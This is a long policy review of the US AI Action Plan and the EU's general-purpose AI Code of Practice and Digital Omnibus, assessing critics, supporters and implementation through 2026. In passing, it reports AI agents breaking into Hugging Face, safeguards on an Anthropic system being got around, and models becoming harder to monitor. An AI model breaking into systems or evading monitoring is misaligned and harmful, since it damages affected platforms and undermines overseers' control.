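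The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Sparks called this "absolute nonsense", arguing that an agency with that much power over AI would in effect regulate the whole internet.

### Three critics in Brooklyn

Hendrix (2025) recorded the podcast *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* on the day the plan was released, before the executive orders were public. His guests were Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Maia Woluchem of Data & Society and Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition. He introduced them as experts, and all three opposed the plan.

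Their best material was about the bargaining power of state and local governments. Gerety said that companies arrive in a state wanting as much electricity as a city and as much water as a town, then ask for tax breaks. A finished data centre might employ 20 people. Local officials badly needed the tax revenue and construction jobs, so Gerety did not think they were betraying the public. With enough bargaining power, a state could make a company pay for grid upgrades and renewable energy in return for permission to build. Gerety feared that the plan would reduce that power by threatening the funding of states that protected their water or electricity customers.

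Woluchem described the same choice in Pennsylvania, where people in former steel towns told researchers that the alternative to a data centre was a jail or an immigration detention facility. Woluchem also worried about the health and environmental costs of reviving coal and fracking to power AI. On jobs, Myers West dismissed the plan's retraining schemes as a "feint at economic populism" and wanted workers to help decide whether and how employers use AI. Hendrix pointed out that some construction unions were very excited about building data centres. Woluchem replied that politicians at a recent AI and energy summit in Pittsburgh talked a lot about labour but did not include it.

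The guests offered few figures, and Gerety gave no source for the 20 jobs. The other side's figures were also hard to check. Myers West had tried to follow the footnotes in an OpenAI paper on the economic benefits of data centres, but found broken links or estimates credited to consultants whose work was not public. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, a mostly favourable account of the plan's first year, reports that environmental groups and local communities had also objected to the energy and water use.

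Myers West also said the funding threat might extend beyond AI grants. The plan's wording suggests otherwise, because both sentences on the subject refer to "AI-related" funding. But the December 2025 executive order did extend the threat beyond AI grants, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

On the podcast, Myers West also feared that the plan would encourage Congress to revive the moratorium in the autumn. Sparks thought the administration was unlikely to repeat that strategy. Myers West's forecast was right, as House Republicans tried to revive the moratorium in November, but the attempt was fairly easy to predict. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, by the end of July, Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the House moratorium, was already saying that Republicans would keep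 pushing for a freeze and that he would consider a two-year version.

Myers West promoted an alternative, the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups had launched just before the White House released its own plan. They wanted AI policy to provide stable jobs, clean and affordable energy and safe online spaces for children. They also wanted teachers, health workers and affected communities to decide where AI is used and whether to use some systems at all. It is a statement of aims more than a plan, since the coalition left the "concrete pathways" to its members. All three guests' organisations belonged to the coalition. Myers West mentioned their ideas when describing the project, but a listener could easily have missed this connection.

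### Whose reactions appeared

Tech Policy Press carried a wider range of opinion in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), a collection of 16 statements. Nine were critical as printed, five were favourable and two were mixed. Three of the favourable statements came from technology trade groups. The other two came from Adam Thierer, who had proposed the original "learning period", and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation. Omaar thought Americans would support the plan only if they saw practical gains such as lower energy bills and better healthcare. Thierer wanted Congress to act because a later president could easily undo the orders.

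Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the government may legally choose which AI services it buys, but may not use that power to punish a company for offering other customers a model that expresses ideas officials dislike. The plan raised this concern because it would limit contracts to developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", which could cover everything a developer sells.

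One of the nine critical statements was less hostile in full than in Iyer's extract. The extract, from Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, ends with the remark that the plan is "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science". In the full statement, *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Garcia then describes the science, praising the plan's support for AI evaluations, interpretability research and open models as "critically important policy pursuits". Iyer linked to the full statement but did not include this praise in the extract.

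A week later, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) published a Perspective, *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*. All three work for Public Citizen, another member of the People's AI Action Plan coalition. They called the funding condition "moratorium lite" and, like Thierer, warned that a future administration could reverse the policy, though they expected years of litigation as a result. They argued that the main obstacle to new data centres is electricity, so offering federal land would not help much. They added that the permitting order's definitions implicitly excluded projects powered by wind and solar.

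Branch and colleagues were less reliable on the "woke AI" order. They wrote that agencies would have to reject models that used DEI-related training data or outputs, but according to the House Science Committee's summary, developers may comply by disclosing information about a model, such as its evaluations. Their doubts about whether officials would apply the order fairly were better founded. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly won a large defence contract even though its chatbot, Grok, had recently called itself "Mecha Hitler".

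This coverage quoted the plan's supporters only briefly. Lau and colleagues added praise from Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Palantir, but the coverage left out the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown Law, both of which would have improved the debate. The foundation argued that the worst barriers to AI are old rules in health, finance and education that were written without AI in mind, which is a better case for deregulation than the trade groups made. It also criticised the plan for having no strategy against AI-enabled government surveillance. Sparks noted that the White House had ignored one of the industry's biggest requests, legal protection for training models on copyrighted material. This counts against the AI Now Institute's claim that Big Tech interests wrote the plan, though the companies got much of what they wanted.

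### Testing and interpretability

The plan still covers some AI safety research, although Lima-Strong's opening sentence presented it as a further break with Biden's focus on AI safety and Iyer's introduction said much the same. In a section on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain a model's output and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

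Another section proposes evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, test sites and meetings at least twice a year. A third assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. CAISI would also check foreign models for backdoors. On biosecurity, the White House wanted to require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

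Sparks was therefore wrong to write that the plan "wholly neglects" public concerns about AI safety. But the plan does not require developers to submit their models for testing, and its interpretability section sets no budget or deadline. AEI, a conservative think tank, thought the interpretability proposals lacked the necessary urgency and scale, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places these proposals "at the heart" of the plan.

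Tech Policy Press covered little of this. Lima-Strong gave the security tests half of his last sentence and did not mention interpretability. The podcast, the Perspective and Iyer's own summary of the plan mentioned neither. Readers learned about this part of the plan mainly from people Iyer quoted. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the plan was about "increasing oversight of AI systems" without hard rules, and Samir Jain, in a mostly negative statement, welcomed the support for evaluations.

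This was a serious omission, and it looks worse now. In July 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that extremely powerful autonomous systems were plausible within 18 months. A year later, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security seemed prescient after major advances in models' cyber abilities and autonomy.

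### What the administration carried out

By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Nine more were in progress, and the center could not verify the other 33 from public records. Most of the evidence it found was paperwork, such as guidance, calls for proposals and new programmes.

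The funding threat stopped bills in Louisiana before officials had finished the rules for the money. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) that legislators withdrew bipartisan AI bills in spring 2026 after several of them heard that federal officials had threatened the state's broadband money. The December order had targeted the part of that money not needed for building networks. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of September to learn how they could use all of it.

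The FTC's review also led it to cancel a 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, in December 2025. The agency cited the plan, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as its first action under the plan. This supports Lima-Strong's concern only weakly, because the commission also found that the original complaint had not met the legal standard.

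Progress on infrastructure and exports was slower. The Wilson Center found two data-centre projects in the faster permitting process but no completed data centre that it could attribute to the plan. Branch and colleagues had predicted that Trump would use emergency powers to force data centres on Democratic states, but the Wilson Center's review mentions no such case. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the export programme but had not publicly named any winners.

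CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and had worked with its British counterpart to assess the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results, and no sign of the new enforcement for DNA screening. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's most advanced systems after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

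## The EU's Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, thirteen days before the White House released its AI Action Plan. Developers of general-purpose models had to start complying with the AI Act on 2 August, but the Act left many details open. For example, it requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying how, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025).

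The Code supplies that detail in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first contains a form for documenting the model, and the second gives practical ways to follow EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on whether training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must follow a written safety framework and assess risks before releasing a model, according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. The chapter names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, "harmful manipulation", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

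Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that refuse must still obey the Act and prove their compliance in some other way.

Tech Policy Press explained the Code in a podcast on 13 July, *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025). Ramsha Jahangir interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who covered AI for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi thought regulators would judge every company by the Code, whether or not it had signed. He said the Commission badly wanted signatures because many people in Brussels had come to see the AI Act as an obstacle to innovation, and the best reply was a list of AI companies willing to follow it. The Commission had therefore suggested a grace period for signatories, at first only in private meetings.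 Bertuzzi said companies that refused would be "putting a target on [their] back", but he wasn't sure the Commission would follow through, since it had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, though Jahangir's introduction listed this among the duties of the Code's signatories. Bertuzzi thought the template for these summaries might prove more significant than the Code. Copyright holders struggle to prove that a company trained a model on their work, and even a summary could help them sue, in America as well as Europe.

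He was pessimistic about enforcement. The Commission had spent almost a year looking for someone to run its AI safety unit and still had no lead scientist. Almost no EU country had appointed the national authorities that were due by 2 August. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, and it was unclear whether a model would keep this extension after a major update.

### Too strict or too weak?

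During the drafting, companies complained that some of the Code's measures were unfeasible and that others fell outside the Act's scope, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called for measures that set outcomes instead of prescribing methods. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. Caroli and Uuk (2025) opposed the request in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, a Perspective published on the same day as the Code. They blamed the Code's delay from May to July partly on criticism from American companies and the Trump administration.

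Another Perspective, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), made the opposite complaint to the industry's. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance group. They wrote that nearly 1,000 participants had worked on the Code, but that towards the end the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They also thought it was a mistake to measure the Code's success by Big Tech's signatures, because a company could then win concessions by threatening not to sign. They argued that refusals had little to do with the content, since Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before there was a final text.

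The point about Meta is good, but Nemitz and Oueslati did not identify a measure that the companies had weakened. Others were more specific. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the March draft left discrimination and privacy off its list of selected systemic risks, although the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights. Neither discrimination nor privacy is among the four risks named in the final chapter. Jahangir mentioned on the podcast that a group of European Parliament members had accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment. It is harder to establish that lobbying caused these changes.

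Both complaints can be true, since drafters can add detail that the Act lacks and still drop protections. Bertuzzi had spoken to people on all sides and found nobody really happy, though campaigners were "mildly happy" and model developers were the least satisfied. The companies' complaint is weaker because the Code is voluntary. A developer that thinks a measure exceeds the Act can comply with the Act in another way, although this takes more work.

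Most of the leading developers signed the Code anyway. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Bertuzzi had worried that if companies could choose among the commitments, all the main developers might avoid the same ones and make part of the Code meaningless, but xAI is the only company listed as having signed in part.

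### The Omnibus proposal

By the summer of 2025, campaigners thought the politics had turned against the AI Act. In August, Rodelli and Chander (2025) wrote in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* that the world in which the EU had drafted the Act was "largely gone". Von der Leyen had promised in Paris to cut red tape, and on 19 November the European Commission proposed two laws to do so. One, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and other data laws.

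Jahangir had reported on leaked drafts nine days earlier, in *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI* (Jahangir, 2025). The article is a useful guide to what worried privacy groups, but all four people it quotes opposed the package, and it covers the Commission's reasons in only a few phrases. It also gives the wrong year for the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, not "earlier this year".

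The best-known proposal was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The leaked drafts suggested a one-year delay, but the Commission eventually asked for up to 16 months for the listed uses.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought another change was much worse. In *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus* (Leufer, 2025), a Perspective published on the day of the launch, he explained that the Commission's original 2021 plan for the Act treated an AI system as high-risk if it had one of the listed uses. During the negotiations, lawmakers let a provider (the company that develops or sells the system) avoid the high-risk rules by deciding that its own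 system posed no significant risk. A provider that used this exemption had to say so in a public database. The Commission now wanted to drop this registration requirement. Leufer argued that regulators would then have no way of knowing which providers had exempted themselves, and that careless companies would gain an advantage over honest ones.

The third dispute was about the GDPR proposal's rules on using personal data to train AI. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or "legitimate interest", which lets the company argue that it has a good enough reason to use the data without asking. The Commission wanted to confirm that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest and to allow some use of sensitive data. The privacy group noyb told Jahangir that people would rarely know a company was using their data and would find it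 nearly impossible to object.

Noyb also warned that a narrower definition of personal data would remove protection from identifiers such as advertising IDs. In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) called this change "hardly groundbreaking" because it would only write a recent European court judgment into law. Jahangir's article does not mention that judgment.

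### A hiring system

Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs for employers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a high-risk use. The original Act would have required the company to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias and keep detailed technical documentation from 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the version of the AI Omnibus that became law, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027. During the 16-month delay, a rejected applicant has to rely on older laws, which the Commission considers insufficient for AI.

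The delay can also last much longer than 16 months. High-risk systems already on the market before the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly. If the company starts selling its software in October 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

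The delay gives companies another 16 months to release systems that qualify for the Act's existing exemption for older systems. Leufer called the delay bad but "fundamentally only about delaying" the rules, which underrates this effect. It is hard to predict how many companies will benefit, because they update software often and a large enough update ends the exemption.

Registration would affect a different kind of hiring tool, such as a program that only puts CVs into a standard format. Its provider might reasonably decide that it posed no significant risk. Under the Commission's proposal, the provider would have kept a record of this decision but would not have told the public. An authority could ask to see the record only if it knew that the program existed.

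### Was the delay justified?

The Commission mainly argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. A standard turns a general duty, such as keeping adequate documentation, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The European Union gave the same reason in the final law, adding that many national authorities were also late and that keeping the old date could raise costs significantly. It said the changes would not reduce protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

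The lack of standards was a real problem. Bertuzzi had said in July that a good standard can take up to four years to write, while the Act allowed two. But he also saw a problem with postponement, since the companies and campaigners who negotiate standards may need a deadline to reach agreement. The promise about rights is less convincing. People who apply for jobs in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act would have given them, even if the rules are unchanged when they take effect. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment for the package, and noyb said some Commission departments had only five working days to review a draft of more than 180 pages.

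Mark MacCarthy, who had celebrated the end of "AI safety" in Paris, and Kenneth Propp, a former American diplomat in Brussels, were much calmer than Leufer. They described the AI Act changes as minor, including the end of public registration, and noted that providers would still have to document their decisions. Leufer had the better argument here, because a private record is of little use to an authority that does not know to ask for it.

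They also denied that the Commission had "caved" to the Trump administration. The proposal did not touch the EU's laws on online content and digital competition, which Washington disliked most. Within weeks, the Commission had also fined X €120 million and opened investigations into Meta and Google. These actions show that the Commission was still willing to confront American companies, but they do not rule out some American influence on the Omnibus. Jahangir had cited a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met American technology executives in May to promote plans for simpler rules.

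MacCarthy and Propp were more persuasive when they questioned whether the changes would help European companies. They thought Europe's divided market, weak capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws held companies back more than digital rules did, and that subsidies and priority access to energy for data centres would help more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also doubted the benefits, but because she thought the Act overregulates and the reform did too little about it. She called the final changes "more cosmetic than real".

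### What became law

Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the member states followed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline. Parliament and the member states had changed several of the Commission's proposals:

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027, or six months after standards were ready if that came sooner | 2 December 2027 |
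| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, or 12 months after standards were ready if that came sooner | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems whose providers judge them not high-risk | No public registration | Public registration with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Any AI system, where necessary | Any AI system, but only where strictly necessary |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
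| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a particular level |

The critics were right about the delay, which is even firmer than the Commission proposed because the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready. Bertuzzi forecast a pause of around one year. That was correct for the rules on regulated products, originally due in August 2027, but four months too short for the rules on uses such as hiring.

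The public register survived, although Leufer had written that a recent vote on environmental rules should have "shattered" any hope that Parliament would rescue the safeguards. Parliament and the member states also added a ban that does not appear in MacCarthy and Propp's summary of the proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

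The Commission put its proposed change on training data in a separate GDPR proposal, so the new AI law doesn't settle that dispute. The law does allow more companies to use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, but only to find and correct bias. They must show that other data would not work and delete the sensitive data afterwards.

### Enforcing the Code

The Omnibus left the duties behind the Code almost unchanged. It does not amend the articles that set out what model developers must do, and its delay to the high-risk rules does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But it removed the Commission's power to approve the Code and so give it official force across the EU, on the grounds that codes of practice have only limited legal effect. Nemitz and Oueslati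 had argued that the Commission could use this power without the companies' signatures. The Commission still assesses whether the Code is adequate, and developers can still use it to show compliance.

Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the Code. Bertuzzi had moved to Euronews by then, and the summary of his article *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) calls Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

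Tech Policy Press was more cautious. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Joana Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission had at last found a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, whom it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

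The powers took effect just after agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. He said supervision had been very cooperative until then. This suggests Bertuzzi was right to doubt that companies that refused to sign the Code would quickly face trouble. The office now expected developers to have signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way, and it asked developers of systemic-risk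 models extra questions.

In October the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

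*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described these questions alongside an open letter from The Future Society and other groups. The signatories urged the EU to follow up the questions with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check the computing use and test results that developers report, since the strictest duties now depend largely on what companies declare.
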